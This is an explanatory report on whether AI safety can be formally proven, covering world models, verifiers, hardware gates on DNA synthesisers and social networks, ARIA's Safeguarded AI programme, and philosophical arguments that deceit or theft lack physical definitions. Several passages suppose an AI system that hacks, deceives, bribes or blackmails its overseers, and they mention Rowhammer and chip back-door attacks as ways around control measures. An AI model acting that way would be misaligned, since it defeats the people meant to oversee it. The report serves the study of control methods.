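# Whether Safety Outcomes Involving People and Institutions Can Be Specified in Physical Terms

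## What a proof of safety says about the world

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. An engineer writes a precise description of the system, usually a program or a circuit, and of what it must or must not do. A proof then establishes that the requirement holds for every input, including those that no tester thought to try. The method works on real machines. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme of that name, that verified software withstood sustained attack by expert testers in a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, even aboard a manned helicopter. This software included seL4, the small core of an operating system. However, the work needed for a proof has historically scaled badly with the size of the system.

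Several researchers want proofs of this kind for advanced AI because, they argue, tests can find failures but cannot rule them out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. A test result also holds only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that estimate may no longer hold once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. As an alternative, the paper describes guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals in which a proof, or at least a proven bound on the chance of failure, replaces a good test record. Researchers disagree about whether such proofs can cover harms that involve people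 and institutions, such as manipulation or economic disruption.

### World model, safety specification, verifier

Guaranteed safe AI has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs change the world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, or bounds how far it does.

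In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal version, the AI system is a policy, which maps everything the system has observed and done so far to a probability distribution over its next action. The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because the modeller may not know the right probabilities. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. If the number is in the acceptable range, the system passes. A trusted device or program, called a gate, can then block the system's output until the verifier approves it.

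The verifier is the best understood of the three. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, so people can let an untrusted AI system search for the proof and trust only the checker. But the checker cannot compare the world model with the world. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps justifies a confidence of only (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system will meet the specification. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that confidence is about 37%.

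Some specifications need no world model. For example, an image classifier is robust, in one common sense, if small changes to a picture never change the label. This is a relation between inputs and outputs, so a proof of it need not model anything outside the program. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original thesis of the British programme, holds that such specifications cannot express any physical kind of safety. "Nobody gets hurt" is a claim about outcomes, and the same output can have very different outcomes in different surroundings. How harmful a chatbot's advice is, for instance, depends on who follows it, in what situation, and on many other facts that are not in the text.

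The specification therefore determines how much the world model must contain. In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the model should cover every potential effect of the AI system that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too much. The world model in their self-driving car example already includes models of humans, with their preferences and objectives.

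### Specifications as sets of trajectories

A trajectory is a whole course of events rather than the state of the world at one moment. In the simplest case, a safety specification is a set of permitted trajectories.

A robot arm might be required to move no faster than 25 centimetres per second whenever a person is less than one metre away. A trajectory records the arm's speed, *v(t)*, and its distance from the nearest person, *d(t)*, at every moment *t* of a working day. The permitted trajectories are those in which, at every *t*, either *d(t)* is at least one metre or *v(t)* is at most 25 centimetres per second. Proving the arm safe means proving that every trajectory possible under its controller, according to the world model, is permitted. A weaker guarantee would bound the chance of a trajectory that isn't permitted at, for example, one in a million. Both proofs need a world model because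 the controller outputs motor currents, while the specification is about speed and distance. Whoever builds the model has to supply the arm's mass, its load, the friction in its joints and some limit on how quickly a person can step into range.

The speed rule can be checked one moment at a time, but a rule that the arm must stop within half a second of touching someone requires a record over time, because a snapshot doesn't show how long ago the contact began. Dalrymple also lets a specification refer to the probabilities of trajectories, including trajectories that did not happen. One of his examples is an upper bound on the probability that the AI controller injures a person who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This condition can't be checked from a single trajectory, because it compares what happens under the controller with what would have happened without it. Such a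 specification still relies on a set of possible courses of events and a division between the acceptable and unacceptable ones.

### Sound abstraction

A usable world model has to be simpler than what it describes, because no one can compute with every detail of a room, let alone a city. A proof about the simple model carries over to the detailed one if the simple model is a sound abstraction, meaning it allows for everything the more detailed system can do, and perhaps more.

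In a detailed model of a room with a thermostat, the temperature is continuous. It rises by at most one degree a minute while the heater is on and never rises while the heater is off. The simplified model has three states: cold (below 18 degrees), normal (18 to 24) and hot (above 24). With the heater on, a cold room can stay cold or become normal, and a normal room can stay normal or become hot. With the heater off, a normal room can stay normal or become cold, and a cold room stays cold. If the thermostat switches the heater on only when the room is cold, no sequence of these changes leads from cold or normal to hot, so checking a few cases covers infinitely many temperatures.

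The result depends on the list of changes being complete. If a modeller left out the change from normal to hot because it seldom happens, a faulty thermostat that never switches off would pass the check in any room that starts at a normal temperature. Extra changes do less damage. The simplified model lets any normal room become hot within a minute, although a room at 19 degrees cannot. A thermostat that heats up to 21 degrees is safe but fails the check, because the three-state model does not distinguish 21 degrees from 24. Allowing extra changes keeps the check sound but produces false alarms like this one, and coarser models produce more of them.

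Dalrymple and colleagues define when an abstraction of a system that involves chance is sound. They require a rule for translating detailed states into simplified ones, and then compare two procedures. The first runs the detailed system for one step and translates the result. The second translates the starting state and runs the simplified model for one step. The abstraction is sound if the results of the second procedure include everything the first can produce.

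Both sides of this comparison are mathematical descriptions. If the afternoon sun heats the room while the heater is off, the detailed model was already wrong, and the proof of soundness does not help. In *Safe Temperature Regulation*, Isasa, Abou El Wafa and colleagues prove a real temperature controller safe in a standard simplified model of heat flow, which gives each of two connected bodies a single temperature. They validate the result in the real world as a separate step.

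The other difficulty is size. *Scalable Formal Verification via Autoencoder Latent Space Abstraction* (2025) notes that an abstraction grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the system. If one room has three possible states, ten rooms have 59,049 combined states, and a hundred have about 5 × 10⁴⁷. When the dynamics are complex or partly unknown, it is also hard to work out which abstract states can follow which.

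### From no world model to the laws of physics

World models differ in how much confidence they can support. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them by how much safety each approach would bring if it succeeded.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation. |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box. |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models with probabilities. Developers can test whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made, such as those in the scientific literature. |
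| 3 | One or more causal models with probabilities, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have audited in full. |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena, with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world. |

At Level 1, a simulator can predict well and still be misleading. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show a world model to be safe, since errors in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates. Some current research tries to go beyond Level 1. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn both a predictive model and a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse, and it cites earlier work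 in which the error of a learned abstraction is measurable. A small measured error is still a weaker guarantee than soundness, because an event too rare to appear in the data can also be missing from the model.

The thermostat example left open which detailed description to trust. Level 4 relies on fundamental physics, because the best current theories appear to be completely accurate within certain domains. The specification must therefore also require that the system never leave the conditions in which those theories are known to hold. A model of the thermostat would be built in layers rather than calculated directly from elementary particles, just as science treats fluids as made of molecules, molecules of atoms, and atoms of particles. Each step would include a proof that the coarser layer is a sound abstraction of the finer one, so a proof about the top layer would also hold for the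 bottom. The paper calls the approach very ambitious and names the immense amount of computation needed to produce and verify the models as a main challenge.

The paper also doesn't expect Level 4 or 5 to cover everything. One system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its engineering parts and weaker models of its dealings with people. Sensors might warrant Level 5, but the paper concedes that social phenomena can't be modelled that rigorously. It expects many world models to need to include human behaviour, and suggests handling it through nondeterminism, which means listing the behaviours that might occur without assigning them probabilities.

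The programme that grew out of these ideas has started with the more tractable problems. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, is funding it with £59 million to model and verify critical software and the physical systems that software controls, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI systems had improved so fast that the money would do more good if spent on modelling and proof tools than on specialised AI to use them. Ammann now puts cybersecurity first. Her list also includes macroeconomic, climate and epidemiological models, but she suggests that verification of these may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. That is a large concession for anyone who hopes to prove something about an economy, since a consistent model can still be wrong.

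### What "physical terms" can mean

A call for safety specifications in physical terms can refer to at least three vocabularies.

The most minimal is that of fundamental physics, which covers particles, fields and their states. Level 4 depends on it, though nobody would write the rule for the robot arm in those terms.

Engineers use quantities such as force, speed, temperature, pressure and dose, which are more convenient than the fundamental physical description. Physics connects these quantities to that description, and instruments measure them. Designers of automatic controllers routinely use them to specify that a drone must stay inside a safe region or that a robot must stay clear of obstacles.

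A specification can also refer to the states of devices and channels, such as whether a valve is open, whether a memory chip still holds a secret key, or whether a message has crossed a cable. Dalrymple and colleagues have such states in mind when they propose computers with a proof that no one can log in without the right credentials. These states are physical, but designers define them by convention. For example, a voltage counts as a 1 if it is above a threshold the designer chose.

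Whether an outcome can be specified physically may depend on the vocabulary used. An email leaving a server is easy to describe as a fact about a channel but hard to describe in terms of forces and temperatures, and a description in terms of particles would be unmanageably long. The dispute is about outcomes of another kind, such as whether the email deceived its reader. It is unresolved whether anyone can use any of these vocabularies to write a safety specification that covers manipulation, loss of control and economic disruption, and then prove that an AI system meets it relative to a world model that rests on physics.

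Critics object to both the specification and the world model. They argue that human behaviour and social meaning define these harms, so no physical description identifies the trajectories that contain them. They also argue that, even with a definition, nobody can predict from physics how people and institutions will respond to what an AI system does, so the proof must also rely on unverified models of minds and societies.

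## The case for grounding safety in physics and hardware

The most forceful argument for physical grounding assumes an AI system more intelligent than the people it opposes. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof could restrain even a system that hacks, deceives and persuades better than any human, whether it acts for itself or for a malicious owner. They reason that no amount of intelligence allows a system to prove a false theorem or do something that a proof has shown to be impossible. Omohundro, a computer scientist who also worked with Dalrymple on the guaranteed safe AI paper, names the laws of physics as the only other absolute guarantee.

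### Guarantees that do not depend on trust

Courts deter people who fear punishment, but an AI system may not fear it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want hardware that will not run any program without a valid proof that the program obeys the rules. They are also reluctant to leave the most dangerous decisions to small groups of people. For example, military staff currently carry out the rules for launching a nuclear weapon, and an AI system might persuade, bribe or blackmail them.

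The two researchers add that proof is probably the only way to be safe. According to Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, at least one situation that fits the axioms violates it, and a capable adversary may find that situation.

A situation can fit the axioms and still be impossible in reality, which weakens this argument. If the axioms describe a vault but omit the thickness of its walls, nobody can prove that a burglar with a hand drill will fail, even if the walls are three metres thick. The lack of a proof may therefore mean that an assumption is missing rather than that the system is unsafe. The theorem does support the more modest conclusion that engineers who know exactly why a system is safe should be able to write the reasons down as axioms and derive the safety property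 from them.

### Known physics and the stack of models above it

A physical guarantee also requires confidence in the physics. For this, Omohundro relies on physicist Sean Carroll's *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), which argues that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known. ("Supervenes" means, roughly, that nothing in the everyday world can differ unless something in the physics differs too.) The argument concerns effective field theories, which describe what happens up to a certain energy and leave out details that matter only above it. Such a theory specifies its own domain, so once experiments have confirmed it in that domain, physicists can be confident that it will stay accurate there. The Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity, has passed its tests across a domain that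 includes chemistry, biology and technology. Carroll doesn't call this a proof, and he doesn't extend it to black holes or the early universe.

Omohundro puts the limit of the tested domain at particle energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, roughly ten billion times higher than the energies of chemical bonds, which are below 10 electronvolts. Critics point out that cosmic rays sometimes exceed the limit, and the most energetic on record carried about 3 × 10²⁰ electronvolts. Omohundro replies that such particles are rare and very hard to produce on purpose. The Large Hadron Collider needs a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets to reach about 10¹³ electronvolts. He suggests calculating how much time and energy an AI system would need to leave the known domain, and designing systems that detect the attempt.

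Omohundro connects the Core Theory to a working device through a stack of engineering models, each justified by the one below. In chip design, engineers reason with a digital model of ones and zeros. Below it is a model of the physical layout, and below that are models of electric fields and solid materials. If the layout follows the manufacturer's design rules, the circuit will behave as the digital model predicts.

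In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells over and over, which can disturb the neighbouring cells enough to flip their bits. Attackers have used this to extract secret keys. The digital model of the hardware doesn't include this effect, so a proof at that level would miss it. Omohundro takes this as a reason to verify the lower levels too. His position demands a lot, since an adversary needs only one level where the model leaves something out.

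### Whether anyone has derived the steps

Dalrymple and colleagues' Level 4 requires a formal proof that each model is a sound abstraction of the one below. Critics doubt that the stack of models used in engineering comes close to meeting this standard. They say that physicists make different simplifying assumptions for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and that engineers often take their numbers from experiments and overbuild to allow for the remaining uncertainty. One critic argues that an expert who knew quantum field theory but had never seen ice could not predict how water freezes under high pressure.

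Defenders of the stack answer that the approximations are explicit. A physicist knows what each one omits and can do a more exact calculation if necessary. Some simulations of materials start from fundamental physics and have no adjustable parameters. Researchers knew for decades that one standard method underestimated the band gap of semiconductors, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. The error is evidence that they were honest, because tuning their calculations to fit the measurements would have removed it.

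The physics literature supports parts of both positions. *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) defends the view that higher-level phenomena reduce to lower-level laws, but acknowledges that lower-level calculations are usually much harder or nearly impossible, so physicists may have to take a theory's constants from data. *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020) argues that the phenomena an effective theory describes do not follow deductively from the laws of the higher-energy theory. Both works accept that the higher level depends on the lower one, but they disagree about whether it can be derived from the lower level, as Level 4 requires.

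Omohundro concedes that the models in engineering handbooks combine inference from physics with experimental tests. He also names two steps that physicists can't yet justify formally. One is the assumption of molecular chaos, which treats the velocities of two gas molecules as unrelated just before they collide. Physicists use it to derive the statistical behaviour of a gas from the behaviour of individual particles. Omohundro would add such assumptions as axioms and watch for an adversary able to control matter finely enough to violate them.

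A proof can still hold when it relies on a measured constant, because it can cover a range of values. If tests put the viscosity of a lubricant between two limits, an engineer can prove that a bearing is safe for every value between them. But the guarantee is then only as reliable as the tests, which brings back some of the dependence on observed conditions that proof was supposed to remove.

Choosing the right level of detail for a physical model is another problem. In 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro cited the collapse as a failure that better safety engineering might have prevented. A critic asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The proof looks impossible with a model built from basic physics, but it is trivial with a circuit diagram, because power sources on circuit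 diagrams never fail. Omohundro replied that proofs can't prevent physical failures, but they can bound the probability of a failure and limit the damage.

Even a complete derivation, from basic physics, of how bearings and chips behave would not cover the harms in dispute, which involve people and institutions. Carroll himself notes that knowledge of atoms and particles is not much help with psychology or economics.

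### Gates on machines

Tegmark and Omohundro's approach to provable safety can begin without a physical definition of harm. They argue that work needn't wait until someone can formally specify "Don't harm humans", because simpler specifications, such as those for computer security, would already bring large benefits. They would restrict the machines that an AI system would need to cause harm, using rules they call provable contracts. Secure hardware would let a device act only after checking that the action satisfies a formal rule. Further rules would govern changes to the contracts, for instance by specifying a voting procedure.

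The main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA, disperses the virus with drones and spreads its message through automated accounts. Gates could be placed in the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesis machine, the drones and the social network, and the attack fails if any one gate works.

#### A synthesis machine that accepts only approved orders

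The 2023 paper describes design software that would require proof that its products are safe for humans. Omohundro has since said he doesn't expect any automatic method to decide which DNA sequences are safe. Instead, a biosafety board would list approved sequences and cryptographically sign each one, and the synthesis machine would make only those.

The property to prove is then roughly this:

*For every sequence s, if the machine synthesises s, it has first verified a valid signature of the board on s.*

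The rule refers only to the states of a device, so it needs no model of a virus or a human body. A proof must still assume that the chip runs the checking program as designed, that the machine produces the sequence it was told to produce, and that nobody outside the board can forge a signature. The last assumption rests on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are hard but have not proved to be. The device must also detect tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, and a mechanism that erases the cryptographic keys when someone breaks in. They admit that an attacker could trigger this mechanism to disable the machine.

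The proof does not establish that the approved sequences are harmless. The board has to judge that and consider what customers might do with the products. If someone buys two approved fragments and joins them in another laboratory, the machine has still followed its rule, even if the result is dangerous. An AI system could also try to deceive or bribe the board, as it might the staff who control nuclear weapons. The gate reduces the number of people an adversary has to corrupt and makes their decisions enforceable, but whether people are harmed still depends on the board's judgement.

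#### Proof of humanness

To prevent the last stage of the attack, in which armies of persuasive bots manipulate the media, the paper proposes "proof of humanness" but doesn't specify a mechanism. One possibility is a credential that an issuer gives to each person once and a social network checks before it publishes a post.

The provable claim would be that the network publishes nothing without a valid credential. If each credential had a daily limit on posts, the proof could also bound the total. An organisation with 1,000 credentials, each allowing 20 posts a day, could publish at most 20,000 posts a day, however many bots it ran. This is a real restriction that concerns only the states of devices and channels.

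However, the rule doesn't refer to manipulation. A person with a valid credential can paste text that an AI system wrote, or rent the credential to someone else. People can also manipulate each other without any machine. Whoever writes the rule must decide what counts as one person, how the issuer checks it, and how many posts are acceptable. The limit on posts would prevent manipulation only to the extent that manipulation depends on volume, and the proof doesn't establish how much volume affects audiences.

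### Threats that are too complex to model

Critics of the proposal argue that most of the AI threats people worry about are too complex to model physically. To predict from physics whether a new virus is dangerous, a modeller would have to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of activity in a cell of two billion atoms, choosing an artificially minimal cell to make the task manageable. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The critics consider misinformation even harder to model. A chatbot's developer doesn't know who will eventually read an answer, so it isn't clear whose mind the model should include. A genuine photograph can also mislead people if someone presents it out of context.

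The critics also point to the limits of existing proofs. Engineers verified software aboard the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but the proof covered bugs in the program, not the landing. One analysis attributed only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. Defenders cite ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, as a case where researchers applied formal verification to a physical danger, but the model assumed that aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice and have no mechanical faults.

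Omohundro agrees that people can't currently tell what is safe in many complex situations. He concludes that whoever creates a system should have to prove it safe, and that anything unproven should be kept away from the public. This is a strong reply for DNA synthesis, because a laboratory can wait for a signature and most possible sequences are of no use to anyone, so allowing only a short list of approved ones would block little useful work.

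The same policy would be far more limiting for a chatbot. A list of approved sentences would remove most of the chatbot's value and still wouldn't guarantee safety, since a sentence that is harmless for one reader can be bad advice for another. Omohundro also aims to protect "social mechanisms" from manipulation, but he offers no counterpart to the list of approved sequences for this purpose.

#### Proving a program harmless to everything else

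Another critic accepts that programmers can prove many things about a program's own behaviour, such as that it will never run two motors in opposite directions, but asks how anyone could prove that it won't trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Each message the program sends might be ordinary. To rule the bug out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might affect and everything that could go wrong in each. Such a description at least exists for software, because every server runs some definite code. The critic adds that the same task would be far harder in biology.

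Omohundro's approach avoids this problem because it aims to prove that the server withstands every message an attacker could send, rather than that each program is harmless to it. This requires a model of the server and the attacker's possible actions, but not of the rest of the world. The critic grants that proving almost perfect security for a single piece of software would not be especially difficult.

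The reversal works because engineers can redesign a server. Omohundro emphasises that he wants to design systems to be provably safe rather than verify existing ones. People and electorates cannot be redesigned this way. A designer could still limit what reaches them, as the proof of humanness would, but could not prove that no possible message would fool anyone.

#### Whether the proof describes this machine

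A proof about a DNA synthesiser applies to its design, so the critics ask how a customer would know that the machine on the bench matches that design and has no defects or secret back doors. The concern is realistic. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip during manufacture, and a rare instruction charges it a little each time until it gives the attacker access. Their remedies include verified manufacturing, records of each component's history and hardware that is easy to inspect. But the user of a chatbot on a remote server can't inspect anything. Ammann lists the same problem among the open questions of the Safeguarded AI programme, which include how to give people who did not produce a proof good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them.

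### Hijacked cars and the social level

Omohundro's own requirements for self-driving cars extend beyond physics. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* defends a narrow use of proof for such cars and does not claim to solve AI safety in general. In response, Omohundro listed ten ways malicious people or AI systems could profit from controlling cars. Some involve collisions, such as murder for hire, attacks on groups of pedestrians, and a series of crashes to overwhelm the emergency services. Others include extortion, theft of deliveries, insurance fraud, illegal taxi services, and blocking roads for money.

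A rule about speed and distance would prevent many of the collisions, but not extortion, because a hijacker can threaten to destroy a stationary car unless he is paid. It also wouldn't prevent an illegal taxi service, since the driving may be flawless. To cover these harms, a specification has to refer to threats, ownership, insurance contracts or licences.

Omohundro calls for formal models of the relevant dynamics at every level and proof that the whole system meets safety criteria. He also wants manufacturers to supply machine-checkable certificates. He says effective verification techniques already exist for software, operating systems and chips. By asking for models at every level, he in effect concedes part of the objection, because the levels in a self-driving car's surroundings include road rules and laws, which aren't modeled in the stack from particles to circuits.

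The original poster agrees that proofs should cover a car's behaviour, including a hijacker's attempt to redirect it, and that a compromised car should refuse to start. But he would exclude crimes that have nothing to do with how the car behaves. He argues that if a system counts as safe only when nobody can do anything bad with it, the only safe AI is a dictator with enough power to control every outcome. His restriction keeps the specification close to engineering quantities and leaves most of the social harms on Omohundro's list to the police and other institutions.

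Tegmark and Omohundro had already recognised that hardware would not be enough. They write that the contracts require an enormous amount of social design, and they list provably compliant governance as an unsolved problem. They warn that no amount of technical work will suffice if the first company to build superintelligence can take control of its national government. They also hope that networks of contracts could eliminate social dilemmas by making each participant bear the costs its actions impose on others. Physics can help trace the effects of a factory's smoke, but someone writing such a contract must still decide which effects count as costs and how large those costs are.

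### From a gatekeeper regime to resilient infrastructure

ARIA's programme now works on software, but it began with a more political ambition. According to Ammann, its original 2024 thesis was meant to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, which are gates in this report's sense.

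The first change came in November 2025, when ARIA shifted from specialised AI to modelling and proof tools. Dalrymple told ARIA he had thought it more likely than not that he would select no team for the next phase of machine-learning research. ARIA cancelled the phase shortly before applications closed and moved its £18 million to the tools. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a verified firewall for connections across the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once communicated over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet.

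ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects in which AI would control physical systems. According to its programme page, these projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan had assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, but the progress of frontier AI had proved this wrong. Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains as technical adviser.

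In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. A gatekeeper on an AI system protects people only if everyone with a dangerous system uses one, whereas a verified firewall protects a power grid even if the attacker's AI has no safeguards. A single operator can therefore benefit without waiting for an international agreement. The firewall's specification can also be written entirely in terms of devices and channels, for example by requiring that no message reach the control system without valid credentials.

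ARIA says the 2026 funding call for cybersecurity has one track for teams that build and verify critical components and another for teams that try to break them. The second track is necessary because a proof can't show that its model omits something, as the digital model omitted Rowhammer.

The team behind one of the earlier projects is still working on the supply chain for medicines, a system that involves many people. They interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes these people described. The models are based on those interviews and not derived from physics, so their accuracy depends on what the professionals knew and were willing to share.

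The programme is due to end in late 2027. Alongside its technical work, it funds research on how to decide what specifications should require. Ammann also asks whether institutions can absorb the new technology without losing the ways people keep those institutions aligned with human interests. She assigns these questions to interdisciplinary work with the social sciences.

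## Why a harm can be physical and still have no physical definition

Extortion, which a rule about speed and distance cannot prevent, is nevertheless a physical event. The hijacker's threat reaches the car's owner as sound or as light from a screen, and the owner's fear is a process in a brain. Critics of physical specifications can accept all of this, because their objection concerns definitions. It has four premises:

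1. To prove that an AI system avoids a harm, someone must define which trajectories contain that harm.
2. If the world model rests on physics, the definition must be in physical terms.
3. Whether an event is deceit, theft or extortion depends on what people believe, intend and accept.
4. No usable physical description picks out the events that meet such a definition.

If all four premises are true, nobody can prove, relative to a physical world model, that an AI system avoids these harms. Premise 3 is hard to dispute for the examples it names, although it doesn't hold for every harm, since a hand can be crushed regardless of what anyone believes. Most of the philosophical dispute is about premise 4, where the word "usable" matters.

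### What follows from supervenience

According to Carroll, the everyday world supervenes on known physics. If the everyday world includes social facts, two sequences of events that match in every physical detail also match in who deceived whom.

Borderline cases aside, the physically possible trajectories divide into those that contain an act of manipulation and those that don't. Because of supervenience, no trajectory belongs to both sets. The set of trajectories without manipulation therefore exists as a mathematical object, and it could serve as a safety specification. Premise 4 would be false if it implied otherwise.

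But a set can exist even if no one can write it down. Suppose a trajectory consisted of only ten yes-or-no facts. There would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible trajectories and 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of them, since each trajectory can be in or out. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 binary digits, so they can describe at most about one set in 17 million. Every other set takes at least 1,000 digits to describe, nearly as many as the 1,024 needed to record whether each trajectory is in the set.

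This count means that supervenience alone won't provide a usable definition. It doesn't prove that manipulation lacks a short description, since many sets that matter in practice have one, such as "the arm never moves faster than 25 centimetres per second". But philosophers have found several reasons to doubt that social concepts have usable physical definitions.

### One kind of event in many physical forms

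Some everyday concepts do translate neatly into physical terms. *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (Millikan, 1999) gives the example of the cooks' rule that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with NaHCO₃, sourness with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. Each kitchen term has a single chemical counterpart, and the cooks' rule follows from chemistry.

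Economics is different, as Fodor (1974) argued in *Special Sciences*. His example is Gresham's law, which says roughly that bad money drives out good. Fodor accepts that every monetary exchange is a physical event and obeys the laws of physics, a view he calls token physicalism. He denies that these events have anything interesting in common physically. Some involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive":

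*x is a monetary exchange if and only if x is P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ,*

where each *P* describes one physical form. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. The usual example is pain, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, might occur in mammals as brain states, in computers as electronic states and in extraterrestrials as states of green slime. Some critics doubt that such varied forms of pain are possible. Money needs no speculation of this kind, because people have already used shells, paper and electronic records.

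One of the two conclusions Fodor draws from the long list is that it doesn't correspond to a natural kind, meaning a category that appears in scientific laws. For example, it is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat, but Fodor denies that it is also a law that "sunlight on plants or friction" causes "carbohydrates or heat". This conclusion counts against reducing economics to physics, but it matters less for safety, because a verifier can check a long "or" statement whether or not it describes a natural kind. Fodor also allows such statements to connect economics to physics, as long as nobody calls them laws.

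The list also has no end, which is the more serious problem for a specification. Fodor imagines an immortal "econophysicist" who waits until history is over and then lists every monetary exchange in it. Even that list would omit the forms of money that people could have invented but didn't. A safety proof must cover those forms too, because it concerns everything an AI system might do. If a rule against bribery lists only cash, bank transfers and expensive gifts, a system could arrange a job for an official's nephew as a bribe without breaking the rule.

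### Identical objects with different histories

Physically identical things can also differ socially. Suppose a forger makes a banknote that matches a genuine one atom for atom. The copy is still a forgery, because the central bank didn't issue it, and no examination of the note could reveal this.

The same sentence can also be honest or deceptive. A driver who has just seen the barrier gives an honest warning by saying "The bridge ahead is closed." A thief who knows the bridge is open might say the same thing to deceive a delivery driver into turning down an empty road. The sound waves can be identical, because the difference lies in the state of the bridge and in what the speaker knows and wants. A filter that reads only an AI system's output must classify both statements the same way.

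Two thought experiments from the 1970s suggest that adding the brains of the speaker and the listener to the description would not solve this problem.

Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and oceans is a different compound, XYZ. People there call it "water". In 1750, when nobody on either planet knows any chemistry, an Earth speaker and his counterpart may have the same feelings, thoughts and inner monologue, yet the Earth speaker uses "water" for H₂O and his counterpart uses it for XYZ. Putnam also says that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are exactly the same, but he still refers to elms when he says "elm".

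*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) extends the argument from words to beliefs. A patient who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same physical history and sensations, in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments like the one in his thigh. This patient is right when he says that he has arthritis in his thigh. Burge concludes that the two patients have different beliefs, although nothing inside their bodies differs.

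This affects any definition of deceit as causing a false belief. If a medical chatbot told the patient that he had arthritis in his thigh, he would acquire a false belief in the first community and a true one in the second. The chatbot's text and the patient's brain would be the same in both. A complete scan of his brain couldn't show whether the chatbot had misled him, because that also depends on how other people use the word "arthritis".

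The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* explains that these cases are meant to show that some mental contents fail to supervene on intrinsic facts about the person. The contents can still supervene on a larger part of the physical world, since the dictionaries and the other speakers are physical too. But the specification then has to describe that larger part, and the number of states in an abstraction grows exponentially with how much it describes.

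Defenders of physical specifications have a partial answer, because a trajectory includes the past. A banknote is genuine if the central bank authorised it. Where it was printed is a physical fact, so a specification could require that it came from a particular press. But this test would fail if the bank moved its presses or an employee printed extra notes at night, because authorisation isn't a property of the press.

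### Facts that exist because people accept them

Authorisation is what the philosopher John Searle calls an institutional fact, which has the general form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper counts as a twenty-euro note in countries that use the euro. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle contrasts such things with a pocket knife. A knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a banknote works as money only because people collectively accept it as money.

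Institutional facts build on one another. In Searle's example, certain noises count as an English sentence, certain sentences as a promise, certain promises as a contract, and certain contracts as getting married. Institutional facts also depend on others at the same level. Searle's employer paid money into his bank account, and he used it to pay income tax. The employer, the account and the tax all exist because people accept them. Likewise, a rule against theft refers to property and consent, and anyone who tries to replace those words with physical descriptions soon has to describe contracts, courts and legal authority.

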